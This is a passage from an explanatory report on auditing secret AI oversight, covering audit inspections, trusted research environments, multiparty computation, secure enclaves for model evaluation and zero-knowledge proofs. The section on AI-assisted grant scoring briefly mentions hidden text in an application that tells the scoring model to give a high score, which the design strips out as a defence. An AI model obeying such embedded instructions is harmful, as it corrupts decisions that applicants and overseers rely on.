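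An audit firm has no say in which of its audits the PCAOB inspects, according to the board's *2026 Inspections Procedures*. The board picks most of them because they are risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) shows that only 22% of the 2019 selections were random, so inspection results do not measure the overall quality of a firm's audits.

Each report has a public and a private part. Part I.A, which is public, lists audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Part II describes problems with the firm's quality controls, and stays private unless the firm fails to fix them within a year. This gives firms a reason to improve, but investors can't see which firms had problems and fixed them.

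The public part shows how often professional auditors fall short. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the board found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

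KPMG, one of the four largest firms, used leaked PCAOB information to improve its inspection results without improving its audits. It hired people from the PCAOB, who brought confidential material with them and obtained more from a former colleague still at the board. The leaks included the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2016. KPMG staff revised the working papers for those audits after the firm had issued its opinions, and its inspection results improved substantially. SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) announced charges against the people involved. SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and that many of its auditors had also cheated on internal training exams.

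An oversight body could likewise revise its papers if its staff learned which cases a second auditor had drawn. Keeping the list secret is a weak defence, because people change jobs and talk. The commitments in the second step above are a stronger one. If KPMG had published a hash of its working papers on the day it issued each opinion, the leaked list would have been nearly useless, because the revised papers would not have matched the hash.

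The latest inspection results raise the opposite worry, that the inspector has become too lenient. Among the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the number fell from 18 of 64 audits to three, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years, puts the odds of such a drop at Ernst & Young happening by chance at 1 in 6,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

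The firms may have improved, and a change in which audits the board selected could explain part of the fall. But the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and the board didn't publish a study explaining the gains, though it had the year before. Kramer also noticed that the board dated its four reports across nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. That might mean firms had persuaded the board to drop findings from the drafts, though Kramer admits this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts and any appeals secret.

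### Proposals for AI

Most of the AI auditing proposals of 2026 would check companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends adopting soon for the most advanced developers, auditors get more internal information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An inspector could grade a second audit of a government agency on a similar scale, but the paper does not propose this.

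It does propose that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, hold private evaluators to government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees, and assign them to companies, so that a developer could no longer hire a lenient auditor. Neither plan would have anyone redo the work of a government testing agency. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent, and its clearinghouse would depend on government oversight too.

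How much an auditor needs to see depends on what it is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model, the number of questions they could ask and their size. More questions and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups equally, but access to the model's inner workings was decisive in detecting that a developer had swapped in a false answer. The first two experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, and none of the experiments involved an agency. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who suspects an agency of falsifying results needs the raw evidence, and that more summaries will not make up for its absence.

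Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, use a mathematical model of a regulator that tests whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model, and fines the company if it hasn't. They find that the regulator gets better value for money if it announces the intensity of its inspections first, because the company then adjusts its behaviour to a credible threat. A second auditor could similarly publish the size of its sample and keep the selection secret. But the result depends on the fine, and a government agency that loses nothing by failing an audit has little reason to adjust.

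### Who audits the second auditor?

A second auditor can also be lazy, biased or corrupt. This is the recursive enforcement problem again, since a third auditor would need checking too.

One reply is that two auditors who answer to different people and want different results can check each other without a higher authority, as American and Soviet missile inspectors did. In a legislature, the governing party could appoint one auditor and the opposition another. If each had a 30% chance of missing or hiding a mishandled case, and their failures were independent, both would fail only 9% of the time.

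The FBI audits support this reply. The FBI had a strong motive to contest the inspector general's findings and could compare each one with the documents, so it was well placed to expose an unfair auditor. Its agents and supervisors generally accepted the findings. The surveillance court provided a check against leniency toward the FBI by appointing an outside adviser, who judged that the reforms the FBI proposed after the Page review were insufficient. The government then added more.

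The accounting inspections show how the reply can fail. The PCAOB and the SEC are formally separate checks on the big firms, but the SEC chose the board's new members, and both the board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work for Ernst & Young. If Kramer's suspicion is right, one change of government weakened both checks, and the 9% calculation no longer applies because the failures were not independent. Kramer points to two groups outside that hierarchy who could still find out. Firms may show the unpublished findings to the audit committees of the companies that hire them, and Congress can issue subpoenas. But neither group is required to ask, and a company may prefer not to if it likes its auditor.

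Few people have both the clearance and the skill to audit AI oversight, and many of them have worked together. If an agency has favoured a company, both would want to hide it. Rejected developers, opposition legislators and rival states would have a motive to expose it, but they are the people the agency is least willing to let in. Auditors with opposing interests are also better at settling facts than judgements. Either can point to the file to settle a disagreement about a score, but if they disagree about whether a risk was acceptable, the public sees two partisans quarrelling over evidence it cannot read.

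A legislature could still make the two auditors' work easier to compare by giving both some of the same cases and a few files with errors planted by a third party. It could then publish how often they disagreed and how many planted errors each missed. Outsiders would have to trust that the auditors were not colluding, but they would not need to assume that either was honest.

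## Letting researchers analyse secret data under controls

Auditors usually work from a fixed set of questions. A university researcher might ask something that neither the auditors nor the oversight body had considered, such as whether companies that employ former officials get faster reviews. The answer is in the body's files, but the body would lose control of any copies it handed out. Statistical offices, which have worked on this problem for two decades, use *trusted research environments*, controlled settings where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and take out only checked results.

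### The Five Safes

Most British environments describe their rules with a framework called the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to early 2003, when the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal to let academics analyse *microdata*, the individual records behind published statistics. The proposal divided the task into safe projects, people, settings and outputs. Safe data was added by 2008, and a New Zealand researcher later suggested the present name.

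Each "safe" is a question that a designer can answer with weak or strong controls. The table, adapted from Green and Ritchie, compares three ways of releasing the same dataset.

| Safe | Question | Open file | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | No control | Online application | Application reviewed by a person |
| People | Will the users handle it properly? | No control | Licence | Compulsory training |
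| Settings | How well does the system protect it? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated system |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal a secret? | No control | No control | Staff check every result |
| Data | How much detail does it contain? | Fully anonymised | Little geographical detail | Only direct identifiers removed |

A designer has to set the five together. Nobody controls who uses an open file, so all the protection has to come from removing detail. A secure facility controls everything else, so it can leave the data almost intact. Ritchie suggests deciding the level of detail last, once the holder knows who needs the data, why, and where they will use it.

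Publishing sensitive data can be risky even when identities are disguised. In 2016 Australia's health department published medical billing records for about a tenth of the population, with names removed and identifiers encrypted. Within weeks, researchers at the University of Melbourne decoded the doctors' identifiers, and the department withdrew the file. The researchers later showed that a few public facts, such as the dates when a woman gave birth, could be enough to identify a patient's whole record.

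### One request from application to release

The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 wrote this approach into law for government data. For example, an economist might want to know whether small firms that received a government grant survived longer than similar firms that did not.

1. **Application.** The economist describes the question, the data needed, the method and the expected public benefit. A panel under the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, decides whether to accredit the project.
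2. **Accreditation.** The economist proves that they have quantitative training or experience, takes a course on confidential data and passes a test. Accreditation lasts five years.
3. **Analysis.** Staff replace the firms' names with codes and load only the variables that the project needs. The economist works inside an accredited system and cannot copy anything out of it.
4. **Output checking.** The economist asks to take out a table, and trained staff check whether it could reveal anything about a particular firm.
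5. **Release.** Staff send out the approved table, which the economist can publish. The records stay inside.

The Authority publishes registers of accredited researchers and projects, so outsiders can see who is studying what. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information can go to prison for up to two years.

However, the Act only permits departments to share data with accredited researchers. A department that expects an embarrassing answer can still refuse.

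### Checking a small table

Suppose an environment holds an AI oversight body's incident reports and does not release any count below 10. A researcher asks to take out this table:

| Sector | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 41 | 22 | 4 | 67 |
| Finance | 38 | 27 | 15 | 80 |
| Education | 52 | 19 | 12 | 83 |
| Total | 131 | 68 | 31 | 230 |

Health had only four severe incidents, so someone who knows about three of them could learn something about the fourth. The checker therefore hides the 4, but any reader can recover it by subtracting the other figures from the total in its row (67 − 41 − 22 = 4) or its column (31 − 15 − 12 = 4).

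The checker has to hide more cells, which statisticians call *secondary suppression*. Hiding the 22 in the same row and the 12 in the same column is not enough. The "Moderate" column would then have a single gap, and a reader could work out that 68 − 27 − 19 = 22 and use this to recover the 4. The checker also hides the 19, so that every row and column with a gap has two:

| Sector | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
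|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 41 | hidden | hidden | 67 |
| Finance | 38 | 27 | 15 | 80 |
| Education | 52 | hidden | hidden | 83 |
| Total | 131 | 68 | 31 | 230 |

If the number of severe health incidents is *x*, the other hidden cells are 26 − *x*, 16 − *x* and 15 + *x*. None can be negative, so a reader can tell only that *x* is between 0 and 16. Hiding other sets of four cells would also have worked, but would have hidden more incidents.

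The checker also has to remember earlier releases, because a reader could work out one company's figures by subtracting a table that leaves it out from one that includes it. Some agencies round their figures or add random noise instead of hiding cells.

This work needs trained staff, and *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) cites the shortage of them as a barrier to wider use of these environments. The paper describes software that does part of the checking.

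### Sending code to the records

The Digital Economy Act's research powers do not extend to health service data. For patient records in England, researchers can use OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford and its partners built during the COVID-19 pandemic. It covers about 58 million people. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains how OpenSAFELY's developers used the framework in its design.

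Researchers who use the OpenSAFELY platform never see a patient's record. They write their code using dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code on the systems of the companies that supply doctors' software, where the records are already stored. Checkers review the summary results before release. A public log lists every run, so outsiders can see which project ran code and when. In the first major study, in 2020, researchers analysed the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19.

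This arrangement requires less trust in the researchers because they cannot look up a neighbour or photograph a record. An oversight body could use it too, and record the runs in an append-only log. But researchers who never see the records may not notice that one looks wrong, so someone looking for a forged test result would want to read the file.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) argues that the Five Safes encourage box-ticking. An organisation can call its data safe without testing whether anyone could be identified from it, and the framework does not favour methods with mathematical guarantees over weaker ones. It also assesses risk at a single moment, although data that is safe today may become identifiable when someone publishes a related dataset.

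Culnane and colleagues also reject the idea that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. Supporters had compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which an engineer turns one slider up and another down. They think a house of cards is a better comparison. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project, log in remotely and record the screen, so misjudging the researcher undermines the other protections.

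A secure room cannot stop people from remembering what they read. In 2017 Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague described a design flaw in the UK Office for National Statistics' method for linking records under coded names. An analyst could have targeted an individual using only ordinary tools and their own memory. The flaw was not known to have been exploited.

Green and Ritchie reply that the critics misrepresent the framework, because each "safe" is a scale, not a pass-or-fail standard. Ritchie helped develop the framework, so he is defending his own work. They agree that the five dimensions depend on one another and that organisations can use the framework badly. One British government organisation calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless.

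They defend the lack of a risk score by arguing that any score would rest on guesses about an attacker's motives, resources and other sources of information, and that no model can predict whether an authorised user will sell a secret. They also argue that people would trust a precise number too much.

That is a good argument against giving the whole arrangement a single score, but some parts can be measured. For example, a supervisor could slip unsafe tables in among the real requests and count how many the checkers release.

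Culnane and colleagues also object that the Five Safes framework leaves organisations to regulate themselves. British law partly addresses this by making the UK Statistics Authority responsible for accreditation, but the framework itself does not require an outside judge. This matters more for an oversight body than for a statistical office, because the researchers may be studying the body itself.

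### When the data holder is reluctant

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that companies would often prefer to keep private. Article 40(4) covers non-public data held by online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. According to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

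The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve a request. Platforms can suggest how researchers should get access, but under the European Commission's detailed rules the regulator does not have to follow their suggestions.

This independence has not yet produced much access. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused almost four months later, finding fault with five of seven points. One problem was that the team had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's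 lawyers and security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Much of the work falls on the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers may still have to wait after approval, because a platform can appeal, ask for changes or go to mediation, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

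Researchers apply directly to platforms for public data, which Article 40(12) covers, and approval rates vary widely. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to tracking figures on Snurblog. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges.

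Researchers who are given access may receive incomplete data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a test they ran during elections in the United States and Germany. They set up accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded every post the accounts were shown, and then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out almost half of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that a web browser receives. The fields missing from the two tools mostly reflected the platforms' own decisions, such as moderation labels. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had their own record of what users saw.

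The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). This brings an AI company under the access rules, but those rules don't give anyone a right to see the records of a government body that tests AI.

### Opening an oversight body's records

Incident reports would suit a research environment better than an AI oversight body's other records. There are likely to be many of them in a similar form, and many of the useful questions about them are statistical. A researcher could find out which failures recur, or whether the body follows up reports about large and small companies equally quickly. The output rules would have to be based on the number of companies as well as the number of incidents, because all 15 severe finance incidents in the example could have come from one developer.

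Test results are harder to protect because there are so few of them. If a body has reviewed 40 models, a table with at least ten in every cell can have no more than four cells. If only eight developers submitted those models, even a table that met that minimum might reveal whose model failed. Researchers could still answer narrower questions, such as whether an unusual number of scores fell just above the pass mark.

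Decision files are mostly prose, and removing a company's name from a memo will not disguise a well-known model. Researchers could read the files inside the environment, record whether each one contains reasons, a dissent or a late change to the test, and then release the totals. They would work much like inspectors but choose their own questions.

The body should not decide which projects go ahead, since it could reject those likely to embarrass it. Britain is considering a solution to the same problem with social media companies. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) summarises a report on which she is the lead author. It recommends setting up an independent intermediary by law. A 2025 Act already lets the government create a system of researcher access, but the intermediary would still need funding, rules and a technical design.

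For an AI oversight body, a similar panel could judge each project on its method, security and public interest, and ignore whether the findings might be unwelcome. It could decide by a fixed deadline and publish its refusals with reasons. The body could warn the panel that a project would expose a secret, but the panel would decide. The output checkers should work for the panel rather than the body, because the body's own staff could block an awkward result by calling it a security risk.

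Researchers would also need a way to tell whether the body had loaded all its records. If its append-only log listed 312 incident reports but the environment held 290, they could ask about the other 22. Companies could confirm that their own reports had been loaded.

In the American scheme, classification rules would keep most researchers away from the cyber tests, the threshold and perhaps the framework itself. A researcher would need security clearance and an official reason to see classified material, and any computer system holding it would need approval. Officials would have to review the results before release, and those officials might work for the government the researcher was studying. American rules also let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new, so a table of unclassified figures could itself be classified.

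An oversight body could store the dates and outcomes of reviews separately from the classified test details. Researchers without clearance could then study how long reviews took and how they ended, unless officials had classified those facts too.

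## Computing results from data nobody may see

A trusted research environment needs one organisation to hold all the records, but sometimes the records belong to several bodies that may not show them to one another. Suppose AI agencies in three countries want to publish the total number of serious incidents they recorded last year without revealing their individual counts. They could give the counts to a referee, who would then know all three. Two technologies can replace the referee. *Secure multiparty computation* is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can attest to others which program it is running.

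### Adding up three secret numbers

The simplest kind of multiparty computation uses *additive secret sharing*. Each party splits its number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that add up to it. Suppose agencies A, B and C have 7, 2 and 5 incidents. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 107 counts as 7.

1. Each agency picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then works out the third number that makes the three add up to its count. A picks 62 and 18, so its third share is 27, because 62 + 18 + 27 = 107.
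2. Each agency keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each agency adds the three shares it now holds and publishes the result.
4. Anyone can add the three published results to get the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (7) | 62 | 18 | 27 |
| B's count (2) | 35 | 90 | 77 |
| C's count (5) | 14 | 51 | 40 |
| Published result | 11 | 59 | 44 |

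The published results add up to 114, which counts as 14. The answer is correct because the nine shares have the same sum whether one adds them by row or by column.

The counts also stay secret. B sends A only the number 35, which A would have been just as likely to receive if B had recorded 90 incidents. Once the total is known, A can subtract its own count and learn that B and C had seven incidents between them, but it could do that under any method of computing the total.

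If A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from 14 and learn that C had five. No protocol can prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and two of the counts can work out the third. This is harder in a larger group, since all the other contributors would have to share their counts. Large groups, such as the judges of a whole court system, usually send their shares to a few servers that add them up. For a simple sum, nobody can then read a contributor's number unless all the server operators pool their shares.

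The secrecy therefore depends on at least one party not colluding with the others. Mathematics cannot guarantee this, but engineers can make collusion harder. Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* describes a system that used two servers to add up data from users' devices. Its engineers put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's so that no single company could recombine the shares.

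Correctness also depends on the parties following the steps. If B published 60 instead of 59, the total would be 15 and nobody would notice. Stronger protocols detect this kind of cheating but require more computation. The two projects described below used *semi-honest* protocols, which are designed for parties who may be curious about what they receive but will follow the rules.

Addition is fast because each server can add its own shares. Multiplication is slower because the servers have to exchange disguised messages each time. If they hold two secret numbers as *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ and *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃, the product includes terms such as *a*₁*b*₂, whose factors are on different servers. Sorting or matching records takes a great many multiplications.

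### Boston's pay gap

The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps from employers' payroll records. Local businesses pledged to help, but the project stalled. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared the data, and the organisations asked to look after it feared lawsuits. Boston University proposed multiparty computation as a solution.

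Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the protocol:

1. The Council creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes one of them.
2. Each employer's web browser adds a large random number, called a mask, to each payroll figure and sends the masked figure to the university.
3. The browser encrypts the mask with the Council's public key and sends that to the university as well.
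4. The university adds up the masked figures.
5. The Council decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the university's total.

Each employer's payroll was split into two additive shares, the mask and the masked figure. The university could not decrypt the masks, and the Council received only the sum of the masked figures. The software required at least five employers to compute a total. But the university and the Council could have read every employer's figures by colluding, so employers had to trust that neither would risk its reputation or legal liability that way.

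The researchers chose this protocol over more powerful ones largely because people could understand it. A university presentation, *MPC in the Real World* (2016), lists as a requirement that lawyers and executives be able to understand and approve it. The project took two years to go from idea to working system, and explaining it took more effort than the computing. Even then, some employers insisted that the university and the Council sign non-disclosure agreements, although the masked data meant nothing on its own. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with penalties that a court could enforce would protect employers better. They had also considered an existing service with servers outside the United States, but worried that American employers would not know what remedy they had if its operators colluded, a problem AI agencies in three countries would share.

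About 40 employers took part in 2015 and 70 in 2016. By 2017 there were 114, with 166,705 employees, or roughly 16% of the area's workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the latest round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, and that women earned 12 cents less per dollar than men in 2025, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. Massachusetts has chosen the university's platform to collect pay data under a 2024 state law, according to *From Data to Policy* (2025).

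Because the entries are secret, nobody can look through them for mistakes, and one employer that types a figure in dollars instead of thousands of dollars can ruin the total. The web form therefore warned users about unusual figures and let them resubmit until the collection closed.

### Estonia's students and taxpayers

Estonia used multiparty computation for a more complicated task. Of the students who enrolled in computing courses there between 2006 and 2012, 43% had dropped out by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that companies were hiring students before they finished. To test this, researchers had to link education records to tax records, but Estonian law protects the secrecy of tax data.

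The tax authority usually released incomes only for groups of at least three similar people. Bogdanov (2015) reported that this rule would have excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of doctoral students.

*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the education ministry and the tax authority split every value into three shares before it left their offices. Three organisations each received one share: the state information systems authority, the finance ministry's computing centre, and Cybernetica, which developed the software, Sharemind. Because the analysis involved more than addition, it was secure only if at least two of the three hosts were honest.

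The data consisted of 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. The servers took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days, to link the records and prepare them for analysis. A larger set of invented records had taken two and a half days in the laboratory, where the servers shared a fast local network.

Human errors wasted more time. The software treated a person's whole income as unknown if one income figure was missing, so most students seemed to have no income. The team fixed this but lost six days of computing. They lost another eight when an analyst ran the old version of the program by mistake. A third error mislabelled whether students had graduated. Nobody noticed until late in the project because the resulting graphs looked plausible. The hosts then deleted the data on the agreed date, before the analysts could correct all the graphs.

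The study found that computing students on bachelor's courses did not work more than other students, though those on master's courses did. The analysts also ran a conventional study with small groups removed, and its estimates of how many students worked were off by 4% to 13%.

Several institutions had to be persuaded first, which took months:

- The data protection regulator decided that the study, as described, did not process personal data at all and so needed no permission. German legal scholars later agreed about this study, but warned that someone would have to check each new one, because the same software could be told to publish individual records.
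- The finance ministry's computing centre reviewed the source code. It had no cryptographers, so it accepted that other researchers had already examined the protocols.
- The three hosts signed a contract with the education ministry in which they promised not to collude and to delete the data on a fixed date.
- The tax authority agreed to release the data only after its internal control department had reviewed the process, the contracts and the risks.

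The computing centre also handled the tax authority's data, so it could stop the whole analysis by switching off its own server. AI agencies might find this reassuring, because an agency that hosted one of the servers could likewise refuse to take part in any computation it had not agreed to.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave does the calculation on a single machine. It encrypts the memory it uses, so the machine's owner and the cloud company that hosts it cannot read the data. But the program inside could still leak the data, for example by sending every input to a minister.

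*Remote attestation* lets someone at a distance check which program is running before sending it any data:

1. The developers publish the program, or show it to reviewers, who inspect it and calculate its hash.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is called the *measurement*.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
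4. The verifier sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number, using a secret key that the manufacturer has vouched for.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the program the reviewers inspected, and that the random number is the one it sent. The last check rules out an old report.
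6. The verifier encrypts its data with the enclave's public key, so that only the program inside can read it.

The verifier never inspects the machine, so it has to trust the manufacturer's signature. If the manufacturer vouched for a false key, or someone stole a genuine one, an ordinary computer could pass all three checks while its owner read the data. Sometimes the manufacturer also runs the machine, as Amazon does with its Nitro enclaves. A foreign government using an American chip to check an American agency would also have to consider whether the American government could pressure the chip maker.

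Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current enclaves. This matters most when rivals share a machine, because one of them usually hosts it. An enclave can protect an AI company's model from a curious cloud employee, but only weakly against a rival state that hosts the computer. The rivals could put the machine in a third party's building and guard it jointly, but then they would have to trust the guards. They should also not put any secret on the machine that they could not tolerate losing, since a later security fix will not recover a stolen copy.

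### Testing AI models in enclaves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a secret model with secret questions and publish a result that anyone can check. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, questions and scoring program to the score. The statement goes into a public log.

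Later, a customer can use the model in another enclave. Before the model answers, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, so the customer knows this is the model the auditor tested.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and ran three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They had to compress the model to fit it in memory.

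| | Enclave | Graphics chip without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much, mostly because Nitro enclaves run on ordinary processors, which are slow at this work. Using an enclave only about doubled the cost on the same kind of processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

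The compression is a weakness for an audit because the enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The difference in accuracy, which the team attributes partly to the compression, suggests that a test result for one model only approximates the result for the other.

Graphics chips with enclaves have since made larger tests possible. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small first pilot that OpenMined ran with the UK's AI Safety Institute and staff from Anthropic. The team used an Nvidia H100 chip to test an open-source model, standing in for Anthropic's own, on a biology dataset hosted by the institute. In Google DeepMind's later double-blind pilot, the same kind of chip ran a commercial model on secret questions from reserved sets belonging to Singapore's AI Safety Institute and to MLCommons, the organisation behind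 the AILuminate safety benchmark. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class model and another's private benchmark from each other.

The US federal AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluation methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the work will inform voluntary standards.

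### Checking a public agency's secret scoring

These pilots protect a developer and an evaluator from each other. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) instead proposes a way to check a public agency. Suppose a research funder uses an AI model to help score grant applications. The funder keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may suspect that the funder used different rules for someone else.

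In the design, the funder publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules and prompt before it reviews any applications. It hashes each application as it arrives. It then removes any hidden text, which might tell the model to give a high score, and records what it removed. An enclave scores the cleaned application and signs a record linking the application, the model, the rules, the score and the time. This record goes into an append-only log. A human panel makes the final decision.

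An appeal board could use the record to confirm that the funder applied the approved rules to the application it received and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that these checks would not show that the rules were fair or the model was good. Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the funder maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer that an independent body maintain it. The design has not been built, so its cost is unknown.

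An AI testing agency could adapt it by putting its scoring program and secret threshold in the enclave. A developer whose model failed could then ask a judge to confirm that the threshold was the one the agency had fixed beforehand. But a genuine record would not prove the agency had run the test only once. A model's answers vary, so officials could repeat a test until a favoured company's model passed and log only the last attempt. To prevent this, the enclave would have to number its runs in a way officials could not reset, or the developer would have to keep its own count.

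### Choosing between the two

| | Multiparty computation | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for totals, slow for complex analysis | Can run a large AI model |
| Who must be trusted | Enough of the parties not to collude | The chip maker, and whoever has access to the machine |
| If that trust fails | The colluding parties can read the inputs | An attacker can read the data and may be able to forge results |
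| If an input is false | A wrong total, with no sign of whose input was false | A wrong result with a valid signature |

Multiparty computation suits the three agencies that want to add up their incidents. It is far too slow to run a large language model, so an agency that wants to test one in secret will need an enclave. Bicakci suggests running the model in an enclave and combining the scores with multiparty computation.

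If enclaves from several manufacturers all produce the same result, an outsider who distrusts one manufacturer can rely on another. But each enclave needs a copy of the secrets, and as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a single broken enclave can leak them.

Both technologies compute correctly on whatever data they receive, even if it is false. If agency C enters 0 instead of 5, multiparty computation will correctly produce a total of 9. If an official gives an enclave a forged test result, the enclave will process it and sign the result. But the signed record can include a hash of the forged file, so an inspector can later demand the file and compare it with the original evidence.

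The three agencies could get a similar safeguard by publishing commitments to their lists of incident reports before they compute the total. A second auditor in each country could then open the list, check that its length matches the number the agency entered, and look for incidents the agency left out. Without such a check, an agency could enter a false number, and secrecy would keep outsiders from detecting it.

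## Proving that a secret decision followed the rules

A signed result from a secure enclave convinces only people who trust the chip maker. A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An oversight body could use one to prove that a secret score was below a secret threshold without revealing either number.

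### Two balls and a coin

Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin where Ann can't see it, and swaps the balls if it lands heads. He then shows them to Ann, who tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

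Cryptographers require three things of such a procedure:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the steps, the verifier accepts it. Ann can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier. Here the chance is one in 2²⁰.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier could have produced everything they saw without the prover's help. Ben knew each time whether he had swapped, so he could have written down the 20 correct answers himself. He never learns which ball is red.

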